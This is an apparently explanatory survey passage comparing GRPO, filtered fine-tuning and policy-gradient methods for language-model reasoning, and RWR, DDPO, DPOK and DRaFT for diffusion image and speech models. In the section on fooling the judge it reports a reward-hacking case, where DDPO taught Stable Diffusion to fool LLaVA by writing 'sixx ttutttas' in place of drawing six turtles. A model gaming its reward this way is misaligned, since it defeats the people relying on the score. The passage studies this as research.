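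Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the training data to find out why GRPO beats the plain policy gradient. On the Llama model, dropping prompts with only wrong answers gave the largest improvement. Dropping prompts with only right answers and dividing by the standard deviation each helped little. They conclude that GRPO does better mainly because it doesn't train on prompts with only wrong answers.

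All-wrong prompts were so harmful partly because of the reward values. Rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of one half that doesn't change with the prompt's difficulty. If a model solves a problem 13% of the time, all four of its answers are wrong 57% of the time, and training on them lowers their probability without favoring any particular alternative. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, these groups of answers would have had no effect.

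One result also doesn't fit their explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, so it removes the same prompts from the update. But the version with only this change did not earn a higher reward, and its KL divergence grew. The experiment shows that all-wrong prompts harm a policy gradient with a poor baseline, but this harm doesn't fully explain GRPO's success.

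### How much of GRPO is supervised learning?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is close to supervised fine-tuning. A language model's actions only append tokens to the text, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the whole answer is effectively one choice with one reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update is then supervised training with a negative weight on wrong answers.

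One version gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weights. On GSM8K, its accuracy was within about 2 points of GRPO's for all six models tested. For example, Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with equal weights, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO.

The results varied more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 71%, equal weights 66%, and training only on right answers 54%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, training only on right answers did best, at 44% compared with GRPO's 38%.

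Samineni and colleagues call the equal-weights version filtered supervised fine-tuning, but it is effectively a policy gradient because it lowers the probability of wrong answers in fresh samples. It is almost the same algorithm as the plain policy gradient in the table above that drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Their results show that GRPO's exact weights matter little, but they are weaker evidence that filtering can replace GRPO.

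Their analysis also suggests why answers often get longer during GRPO training. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so long wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under both methods that trained on failures, but not under the one that used only right answers. Longer answers alone are therefore not good evidence of better reasoning.

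### A preregistered comparison that GRPO wins

GRPO learns only from prompts where some sampled answers are right and others are wrong, so it also selects data. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether filtered fine-tuning could catch up with GRPO if it used the same kind of prompts.

The task was to apply a series of steps to a range of integers. In one problem, the model had to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and find the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, or a curated set of the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts.

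Filtered fine-tuning sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model before training, then made several passes over the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, sampling 64 new answers at each step. On the easy and mixed sets, each method sampled 19,200 answers in total. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses before training and did 27 tuning runs for filtered fine-tuning, but used a published recipe for GRPO without tuning it further.

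The table shows percent accuracy on 300 new problems, first when the model always chooses the most likely token and then when it samples tokens randomly.

| Training | Filter | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3 / 42.5 | 67.3 / 42.5 |
| Easy prompts | 65.9 / 53.5 | 74.3 / 70.1 |
| Mixed prompts | 69.6 / 54.4 | 78.8 / 77.1 |
| Curated prompts | 66.9 / 51.2 | 77.8 / 76.3 |
| Curated prompts, three rounds of filtering | 70.1 / 58.5 | |

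GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points when the models chose the most likely tokens. Only the 10.9-point comparison was in the registered plan. In that comparison GRPO had more answers than the filter (19,200 against 14,016), but its lead was similar on the other two sets, where both methods had the same number of answers.

Models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers and hit the token limit more often, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Even if every unfinished answer from the models trained with filtered fine-tuning had been right and every unfinished answer from the GRPO models had been wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points. Chaudhry's version of GRPO did not divide by each answer's length, so that division cannot be the only reason answers grow longer.

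Most of GRPO's improvement on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the base model scored 29%, filtered fine-tuning 23% to 30%, and GRPO 41% to 58%.

The filter's gains with random sampling are also less impressive than they look. In a control run, Chaudhry rewarded any finished answer in the right format, correct or not, and sampled accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than with any version of the filter. Random rewards lowered it to 33.6%.

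Curating the prompts did not help. Chaudhry had predicted it would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower after training on the curated set than after training on the full mixed set. Re-evaluating the same model on a different computer changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the drop isn't good evidence that curation hurts. GRPO gained nothing from curation either, probably because it already ignores uninformative groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. On the mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from under 30% at the start of training to between 61% and 70% at the end.

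Three rounds of filtering, with new samples from the improved model in the second and third, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. That improvement is not much larger than the variation between computers. GRPO used failed answers, refreshed its samples 300 times, and had a higher learning rate and more answers. Any of these differences may have contributed to the remaining gap, but Chaudhry did not test them separately.

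With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98% of the 100 problems tested, and the models trained with GRPO solved 96% to 97%. GRPO made the model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve within 64 attempts.

How much compute the filter saved depended on the data and the tuning. On the mixed prompts, its three final training runs took 7 GPU-hours, not counting sampling, and GRPO's three runs took 27. With the filter's tuning runs and the evaluations included, the totals were almost equal, at 31 GPU-hours for the filter and 32 for GRPO.

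### Why both results can be right

Xiong and colleagues filtered new answers from the current model in every iteration, while Chaudhry filtered a single round of answers from the base model. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 10 of its 192 answers are right, and the filter can keep only those, however much the model improves during training. With fresh samples, the number of right answers grows as the model learns.

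The number of prompts differed even more. At 1,024 prompts per iteration, Xiong and colleagues could train for about 840 iterations before repeating a problem. Chaudhry's filtered fine-tuning made four to eight passes over solutions to the same 100 or fewer problems. GRPO used each of those problems about 24 times, but with new answers each time.

Easy prompts also dominated Chaudhry's filtered data. Hard prompts made up a third of the mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions the filter kept. Chaudhry suggests that a cap on solutions per prompt, like the one in ReST-EM, might narrow the gap, but did not try one. Xiong and colleagues' filter also favored easy prompts, so this imbalance alone doesn't prevent a filter from doing well.

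The shared improvement in Xiong and colleagues' experiment may also hide differences between the methods. They measured accuracy with random sampling, and every method more than doubled the Qwen model's score. Part of that gain may have come from the model learning to finish and format its answers, as happened in Chaudhry's control, which did not reward correctness.

Based on these studies, a developer with few training problems has good reason to prefer GRPO. Filtered fine-tuning with clipping is a reasonable alternative, at least for maths, when the developer has hundreds of thousands of problems and resamples frequently.

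GRPO may have a larger advantage on tasks with many steps. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used RAFT and GRPO as baselines for their own method, so they had little reason to favor either. Across three Qwen models and nine benchmarks, GRPO scored higher than RAFT in 23 of 27 comparisons. One of the largest gaps was on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, where a 7-billion-parameter model averaged a reward of 0.38 with GRPO and 0.20 with RAFT.

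RAFT was sometimes the safer choice, however. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 with RAFT and 0.72 with GRPO. Shi and colleagues also show a GRPO run there in which the KL divergence from the reference model rose above 10 after step 200.

### What failed answers add

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied the two parts of the update separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones, using 7,500 MATH problems and eight new answers per prompt in each batch. The table gives results on the MATH test set in percent.

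| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Training only on wrong answers gave almost the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO and kept the base model's pass@256. Training only on right answers, which amounts to filtering fresh samples, lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and entropy fell quickly, as it did with RAFT++.

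The three-output model from earlier, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, shows how a model can improve from wrong answers alone. Suppose only C is right and the model draws A. The update lowers A's score by 0.4 and raises B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.1. B gains more than C even though B is also wrong, but later draws of B will lower its score. By contrast, training on a right answer lowers every other score, including those of right answers the model didn't draw.

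Penalizing failures also does limited damage. The change in a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the scores of tokens the model is almost certain about, such as those required by grammar, barely change even in a wrong answer. Once the model stops making mistakes on a prompt, training on failures stops changing its answers to that prompt.

Training only on failures works only if the base model already gives right answers a reasonable probability. Otherwise, most of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers. That may be why this method scored zero on Countdown with both Qwen models that Samineni and colleagues tested, though it worked about as well as GRPO on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues also found that, even on maths, accuracy declined after several hundred steps of training only on failures. Accuracy did not decline this way when they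 also trained on right answers with a small weight.

### When filters collapse

Filtering did much worse in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026). Carrino and colleagues trained small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems and removed parts of GRPO one at a time. The table gives percent accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
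| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 41.5 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| RAFT | 14.1 | 67.0 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with positive advantages only | 35.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| Policy gradient on raw rewards | 44.7 | 63.6 | 41.1 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 71.0 | 43.0 |
| GRPO without ratios or clipping | 53.1 | 72.7 | 43.3 |

With the smallest model, both methods that ignored failures collapsed within 20 steps and produced very short answers. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable and that ignoring it encourages reward hacking, but this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the reward collapsed as well.

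The reward may have contributed. It gave 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for the correct format, and RAFT kept the top answer for every prompt, even when all eight were wrong. RAFT could therefore train the model on wrong answers that merely had the right format. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make this worse. If only one of eight wrong answers has the correct format, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a single right answer would get without the format reward. But full GRPO also penalizes wrong answers in groups that contain a right one. Carrino and colleagues did not test a filter that accepts only right answers, so their results don't rule out the kind that Xiong and colleagues used.

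They also found clipping unnecessary, whereas RAFT++ needed it. The two findings are compatible because clipping matters only when the model changes between sampling and updating. If each update uses fresh samples, every probability ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect.

### How much weight should failures get?

Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by giving right answers a tenth of the usual weight. Shi and colleagues instead multiplied positive advantages by three. Without that change, their method's score with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.93 to 0.88 on ALFWorld and from 0.72 to 0.69 on GSM8K.

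The difference in starting accuracy may explain this. Zhu and colleagues' model already solved 63% of MATH problems on a single attempt, so probability taken from wrong answers could move to many right ones. Shi and colleagues were concerned with tasks where most attempts fail, and argue that the failures then overwhelm the few successes. GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, so the number of failures can't be the whole problem. But raising the probability of one right answer gives the model a definite target, while lowering that of seven wrong ones may spread probability over many other wrong answers. Shi and colleagues also trained on corrected attempts that the current model had not produced unaided, so their best weight may not suit ordinary GRPO.

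Failed answers can also contain good reasoning, which GRPO penalizes along with the mistake. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 19,000 responses from DeepSeek's R1, all with wrong final answers. The resulting model scored about 32 points higher than Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on the same number of correct responses raised the score by another 5 to 10 points. Because R1 is a much stronger model, these results are better evidence about learning from a good teacher than about learning from one's own mistakes.

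*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then uses those solutions as negative examples.

Neither a filter nor GRPO gets a useful signal from a prompt when every sample fails. Shi and colleagues address this by having the model diagnose a failed attempt and try again from the point where it went wrong. They remove the diagnosis from the training example, much as STaR removed its hints. On ALFWorld, 65% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's retries scored higher than the original attempt. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding a low-rank adapter to the model during sampling.

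### Using both methods in sequence

Developers often combine the two. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, with several rounds of filtered fine-tuning and added PPO only in the later stages. Meta used reward models rather than a verifier, but the same order may also make sense when answers can be checked. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, models trained with filtered fine-tuning improved faster at first, while those trained with GRPO kept improving after the others had slowed down. Xiong and colleagues did not test switching from one method to the other.

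For R1, DeepSeek also used a filter after reinforcement learning. It trained a model with GRPO, sampled solutions from that model, and kept the good ones. It then fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions and data for other tasks, and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. The filter here turns the trained model's answers into an ordinary dataset that developers can clean and mix with other material, so it doesn't have to find better solutions than GRPO. Returning to the base model, as in ReST-EM, also discards any changes from the first GRPO stage that don't appear in the selected answers.

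## Reward-weighted regression against policy gradients on Stable Diffusion

The first experiments comparing weighted training with policy gradients on large image generators used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, all released in 2022. Because these models are early, the experiments are better evidence of how the methods differ than of how much a newer generator would gain from either method.

### One round of training on human ratings

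In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow its prompts more closely. They wrote about 2,700 prompts that specify a colour, a number or a background, such as "two green dogs on the table", and generated 27,528 pictures. People marked each picture as a good or bad match. About 70% of the pictures for colour prompts were good matches, but only 34% of those for counting prompts were.

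Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on these marks and then fine-tuned the generator to

maximize E[r(x, y) · log p(y|x)] + λ · E[log p(y|x)]

The first average is over the model's own pictures, weighted by the reward instead of an exponential of the reward. The second is over 625,000 captioned pictures from the web and helps keep the model from overfitting to its own output.

Nine raters then compared the new model with the original on 120 prompts. In 50% of comparisons, at least seven of them found that the new model's pictures matched the prompt better. The original won on image quality in 15% of comparisons, and the new model won in 10%.

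The mix of training data greatly affected quality. The table uses FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

| Training data | FID | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-rated pictures | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Plus 16,000 unrated pictures | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Plus 625,000 web pictures | 16.76 | 0.79 |

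Training on the human-rated pictures alone nearly doubled FID. Adding the web pictures reversed much of that increase without lowering the reward. Some pictures were still oversaturated or contained duplicated objects, and pictures for the same prompt sometimes became less varied.

Best-of-n gave most of fine-tuning's improvement in prompt match, with no training and no loss of quality. Lee and colleagues generated 16 pictures per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest rewards. These matched the prompt better than four random pictures in 46% of comparisons, by the same seven-of-nine standard. Compared with this selection, the fine-tuned model was better on prompt match in 20% of comparisons and worse in 10%, but on quality it was better in only 3% and worse in 20%. Selection requires generating four pictures for every one kept.

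Lee and colleagues thought reinforcement learning might do better, because it draws fresh samples and can penalize drift from the original model. They left it to future work because it needs much more tuning.

### Why weighting is only approximate

Reward-weighted regression needs the log-likelihood of each finished picture, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model. Developers substitute the ordinary denoising loss and multiply it by the picture's weight. Papers on diffusion usually write c for the prompt, x₀ for the finished picture and xₜ for the picture with t steps of noise left. The loss is then

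E‖μ̃(x₀, xₜ) − μ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

where μ is the network's prediction of the slightly cleaner picture, and μ̃ is the correct average, which developers can calculate because they know x₀.

With the right weight on each step, this loss gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x₀|c) = bound + gap

The gap between a picture's log-likelihood and the bound is a KL divergence between two distributions over the noisy versions of x₀, one produced by adding noise to x₀ and one implied by the model's denoising. Suppose the log-likelihood is −10 and the bound is −12. An update that raises the bound to −11 may have made the picture more likely, or it may only have narrowed the gap. The usual loss also doesn't use the bound's exact step weights, because they often make pictures worse. Black and colleagues conclude that RWR lacks a theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimizes the reward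 only very approximately.

This objection is weaker for a model that fits its data well. Weighting the pictures in effect creates a new dataset, and a network that learned to denoise it perfectly, over enough small steps, would generate pictures with the tilted probabilities that RWR aims for. *DiPOD* (2026) also notes that, under idealized assumptions, perfect training closes the gap. But a few hundred updates on a few thousand pictures are far from perfect training, so the approximation can still matter in practice.

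### Denoising as a series of actions

Black and colleagues avoided the bound with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action. At each step, the network supplies a mean, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size σₜ:

p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) = N(μ(xₜ, c, t), σₜ²I)

The log-probability of a step is therefore easy to compute exactly:

log p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

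The probability of a whole path from noise to picture is the product of its step probabilities and the probability of the starting noise, which doesn't depend on the network. The average reward over paths equals the average reward over the pictures at their ends, so the policy gradient never needs the probability of a finished picture:

∇E[r] = E[r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c)]

For a single pixel, suppose the network's mean is 0.50, σₜ is 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.62. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.62 − 0.50)/0.10², or 12. DDPO moves the mean towards 0.62 if the finished picture scores above average, and away from it if the picture scores below average.

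The reward is computed only after the last step, so all 50 denoising steps for an image get the same credit, including those that had no effect on the score. These errors in credit average out over many images but make the gradient noisy. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes high variance and instability as known weaknesses of DDPO, especially at large scale.

The estimator above, called DDPO-SF, allows only one update before the samples become stale. Another version, DDPO-IS, corrects for this with the ratio of new to old step probabilities:

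∇E[r] = E_old[r(x₀, c) · Σₜ (p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c)) · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c)]

DDPO-IS clips the ratio as PPO does, but with a limit of 0.0001 instead of the 0.2 common for text. If all 50 steps reached a ratio of 1.0001, the probability of the whole path would rise by 0.5%, compared with about 9,100-fold if they all reached 1.2.

Both versions also normalize the reward by subtracting a running average for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. A below-average image therefore has a negative weight, as in GRPO.

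### DDPO against repeated weighting and filtering

Black and colleagues compared both versions of DDPO with repeated RWR and with a filter that kept the top 10% of pictures for each prompt. All four methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two tasks used JPEG file size as the reward, one favoring small files and the other large ones, with 398 kinds of animal as prompts. A third used an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, with 45 common animals as prompts.

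With the same number of reward queries, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than RWR and the filter on all three tasks. DDPO-IS did slightly better than DDPO-SF, and RWR and the filter did about equally well. On the single prompt "wolf", DDPO-IS raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 queries. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT was much faster than DDPO, but they measured time instead of queries, so their finding doesn't contradict DDPO's advantage here.

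The methods also differed in how often they drew new samples. DDPO drew 256 pictures per round, while RWR and the filter drew 10,000 and then made 400 updates. After 50,000 queries, DDPO had sampled from about 195 versions of the model, while the other two methods had each sampled from five. Each method took about four hours to reach 50,000 queries, although on different hardware.

To test the effect of fresh samples, Black and colleagues varied how many pictures RWR drew per round. Smaller rounds helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR never matched DDPO's final reward. This is good evidence that stale samples explain only part of the gap. But the researchers kept the number of updates per round the same, so RWR trained more on each picture as the rounds got smaller. The eventual decline may have been overfitting, and RWR might have come closer to DDPO with fewer updates per round.

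Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's advantage over RWR to its exact step probabilities, but the weights may also contribute. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out that RWR gives even poor pictures a positive weight, so it still trains the model to imitate them, only less strongly. DDPO instead lowers their probability. Later work also casts doubt on the bound as the main cause. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, on newer models, policy-gradient training converged up to 4.68 times faster when it estimated likelihoods from the bound than when it used step-by-step probabilities.

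Repeated RWR also needed an extra correction to work at all. Stable Diffusion normally uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = w · (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) · (prediction without prompt)

With a guidance weight of w = 5, training only the prompt-conditioned prediction made no difference in the first round, but results got worse quickly in later rounds. Black and colleagues suspect that each update made the guidance weight less suitable, which worsened the samples for the next round. They fixed this by training the guided prediction directly. Lee and colleagues ran only one round, so they would not have seen the problem.

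### Matching prompts, and fooling the judge

Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, to reward images that matched their prompts. The reward measured how well LLaVA's description covered the prompt. The 135 prompts combined each of the 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. Black and colleagues tested only DDPO-IS on this task, so the results don't show whether RWR would have done worse.

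After training, the pictures matched their prompts much better. The base model had never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped. The model improved on it by learning from other animals on bikes. It also improved on new activities, such as "a duck taking an exam". But almost all the pictures became more like cartoons, although nothing in the reward explicitly favored that style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities are more common in cartoons, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

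On another set of prompts, which asked for a given number of animals, DDPO trained Stable Diffusion to fool LLaVA with writing. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA's answers relied on the writing as evidence of the number, and producing something like the word "six" was easier than drawing six turtles.

On the task that rewarded large files, the model eventually produced only noise. Black and colleagues also call this exploitation of the reward, but here the score was accurate, since noise is hard to compress. A better judge would have helped with the turtles, but it wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the objective didn't require the picture to show an animal.

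DDPO had no KL penalty in these experiments. For the example images, Black and colleagues chose the last checkpoint before each model visibly deteriorated. Their reward curves show how well each method optimizes a score, but not how much it improves the images before they get worse.

### DPOK and the KL penalty

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar policy-gradient method at the same time and added a penalty for drift. The exact KL divergence between finished pictures is out of reach, so they used an upper bound:

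KL(finished pictures) ≤ Σₜ E[KL(new step ‖ base step)]

The bound follows from the data processing inequality, because merging all the paths that end in the same picture cannot increase KL. Both models use the same noise size, so the KL of each step is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by 2σₜ². The bound can overstate the drift because it also counts changes along the path that don't alter the finished picture.

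Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with supervised reward-weighted training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used each method to train a separate model for each of four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Both methods used ImageReward as the reward and 20,000 images per model. The supervised method took all of its images from the base model, while DPOK drew ten at a time from the current model and made five updates on each batch.

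DPOK scored higher on ImageReward than the supervised models for all four prompts. Its pictures also scored higher on aesthetics, which it wasn't trained to optimize. The supervised models' pictures were often oversaturated and sometimes scored below the base model's. Eight raters preferred DPOK's pictures for both prompt match and image quality.

The supervised runs also had a KL penalty, so a missing penalty doesn't explain the difference. Fan and colleagues tried two forms. One added a constant to every reward, which made the weights more equal but did little to improve image quality. The other penalized differences between the new and old networks' predictions. It reduced the oversaturation, but a strong penalty also removed much of the gain in ImageReward.

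The penalty worked better with DPOK than with supervised training. On the rabbit prompt, DPOK produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without the penalty, but scored well on both ImageReward and aesthetics with it. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to which pictures are used to compare the new model with the base model. Supervised training uses only pictures from the base model, whereas DPOK uses pictures the new model currently generates, including kinds that the base model rarely produced.

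That explanation is plausible, but the test used only one prompt and 50 pictures per model. Fan and colleagues also did not compare the penalty with stopping training earlier, which had much the same effect on true reward in Gao and colleagues' text experiment. Black and colleagues later used DDPO to train a single model on the same four prompts without a penalty. With a learning rate 30 times as high, it scored higher than DPOK's reported results on every prompt after 20,000 queries, but its aesthetic score on the wolves prompt began to fall within 25,000. A penalty was not necessary for a high reward, though it may have delayed this decline.

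Training on a single prompt is also an easy test. When Fan and colleagues trained one model on 104 prompts from the MS-CoCo dataset, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. With 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. These runs needed 50,000 images and a value network to reduce gradient noise. On "A dog on the moon", adding the value network raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51, so gradient noise had seriously limited the simpler version. Fan and colleagues did not run the supervised method on the larger sets, so it is unclear whether DPOK would have kept its lead.

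### Does the milder method also exploit a flawed reward?

A single round of reward-weighted training uses only pictures that the base model already makes, so the model should have less opportunity than under DDPO to learn tricks like the misspelled caption. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on whether this limit protects against such tricks. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, they ran best-of-n, RWR and DDPO with the same reward models on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

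They first measured how reliable each reward model was, using 27,500 pictures that people had marked as good or bad matches for their prompts. The table gives the probability that a good match scores higher than a bad one for the same prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Reward model | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
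| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

CLIP and BLIP-2 are general models of images and text, while ImageReward and PickScore learned from human preferences. TextNorm is Kim and colleagues' own method. It asks whether a picture fits its prompt better than it fits similar prompts with different meanings:

TextNorm score = exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Σ exp(r(x′, y)/τ), summed over x and the alternative prompts

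For example, ImageReward scored one picture 0.377 for "a deer and an orange" but 1.097 for "a deer", which suggests the orange was missing or hard to see. With τ = 1 and three other alternatives, the picture's TextNorm score is only 0.20. The version in the table combines the normalized scores of ImageReward and PickScore.

For RWR, Kim and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt and trained on the ten with the highest rewards, using a KL penalty. With the less reliable rewards, both RWR and DDPO produced pictures with missing objects or the wrong number of them. The weakest rewards hurt even best-of-n, which leaves the generator unchanged. As n rose from 16 to 256, the pictures with the highest BLIP-2 rewards got worse.

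Human judges compared the fine-tuned models on 30 prompts. With RWR, models trained on TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt match as they lost to models trained on ImageReward or PickScore, and image quality was similar or slightly better. With DDPO, TextNorm's advantage on prompt match was larger, but its images lost some quality. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the annotators whose labels they used to tune TextNorm had mainly judged prompt match, which DDPO, as the stronger optimizer, then improved at the expense of quality.

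RWR is therefore not immune to a flawed reward, and a better reward model helps it too. The experiment doesn't show how much sooner DDPO overoptimizes. Kim and colleagues chose one checkpoint per run, the earliest with the highest win rate against the base model, as scored by the reward model itself. They also tuned the methods only lightly and did not compare RWR and DDPO directly at the same reward.

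### The same comparison in speech synthesis

In *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on WaveGrad 2, a text-to-speech diffusion model. The reward was a network's prediction of how people would rate the recording from 1 to 5. RWR lowered this score from 2.90 to 2.18 and DDPO lowered it to 2.69, and both produced noisy speech. Because the proxy reward itself fell, this was a failure to optimize rather than overoptimization. DPOK raised the score to 3.18. The paper's own method, DLPO, subtracts the model's original denoising loss from the reward and reached 3.65. The score from a separate quality predictor, which DLPO was not optimizing, rose from 3.74 to 4.02. In a small test with 20 pairs of recordings, 11 listeners preferred an earlier version of DLPO in 67% of comparisons and the base model in 14%. DDPO had succeeded on Stable Diffusion without a penalty, but on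 this speech model only the policy-gradient methods with some penalty for drift improved the score.

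## Training image models on the reward's own gradient

DDPO learns only from the score of each finished image, while reward backpropagation also uses the score's gradient. In 2023, Clark and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method called Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT).

### From the score to the weights

DRaFT's usual sampler adds no noise after the start, so the weights θ, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the finished picture. Write one denoising step as xₜ₋₁ = f(xₜ, θ). The weights affect its result directly, and also through xₜ, which earlier steps produced with the same weights:

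dxₜ₋₁/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂xₜ) · (dxₜ/dθ)

Applying this rule to all 50 steps and multiplying by the reward's slope at the finished picture gives the gradient of the score.

Ordinary backpropagation would store the network's internal activations for every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimated that this takes about 1 terabyte of GPU memory for a single picture. Training only small LoRA adapters halves that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores little more than each step's input and recomputes the activations during the backward pass, then reduces it to about 15 gigabytes. Clark and colleagues use both techniques.

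Clark and colleagues also tested DRaFT-K, which differentiates only the last K steps and treats the picture before them as a fixed input. They found that this reduces the computation per update and, more surprisingly, makes each update more effective. The full gradient contains a product of one factor ∂f/∂xₜ per step, and such products easily explode. If each factor enlarged the gradient by 10%, 49 of them would enlarge it 107-fold. They measured gradients that grew with K. Clipping these gradients to a fixed length helped, but the full gradient still performed worse than the truncated one, perhaps because clipping corrects only size. For K above 30, the gradient's direction was also nearly perpendicular to that of the one-step gradient.

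Training on the last sampling step still changes the entire image, because the network uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues switched on the trained adapters only near the end of sampling and found that the adapters had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

DRaFT-LV reduces the variance of the one-step gradient. It adds a little noise to the finished picture, denoises it again, and adds the new reward gradient to the first. With two noised copies of each picture, the model learned about twice as fast for roughly 10% more computation. The extra computation would be greater with a large reward model, because it has to score three versions of each picture.

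Two related methods, ReFL and AlignProp, differ mainly in where they cut the gradient. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced ReFL along with a reward model also called ImageReward, and Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced AlignProp.

| Method | Denoising steps the gradient passes through | What the reward model scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRaFT | All 50 | The finished picture |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | The finished picture |
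| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with new noise | The finished picture and its re-denoised copies |
| ReFL | One, chosen at random near the end | A one-jump prediction of the finished picture |
| AlignProp | A random number up to 50 | The finished picture |

### Speed compared with DDPO

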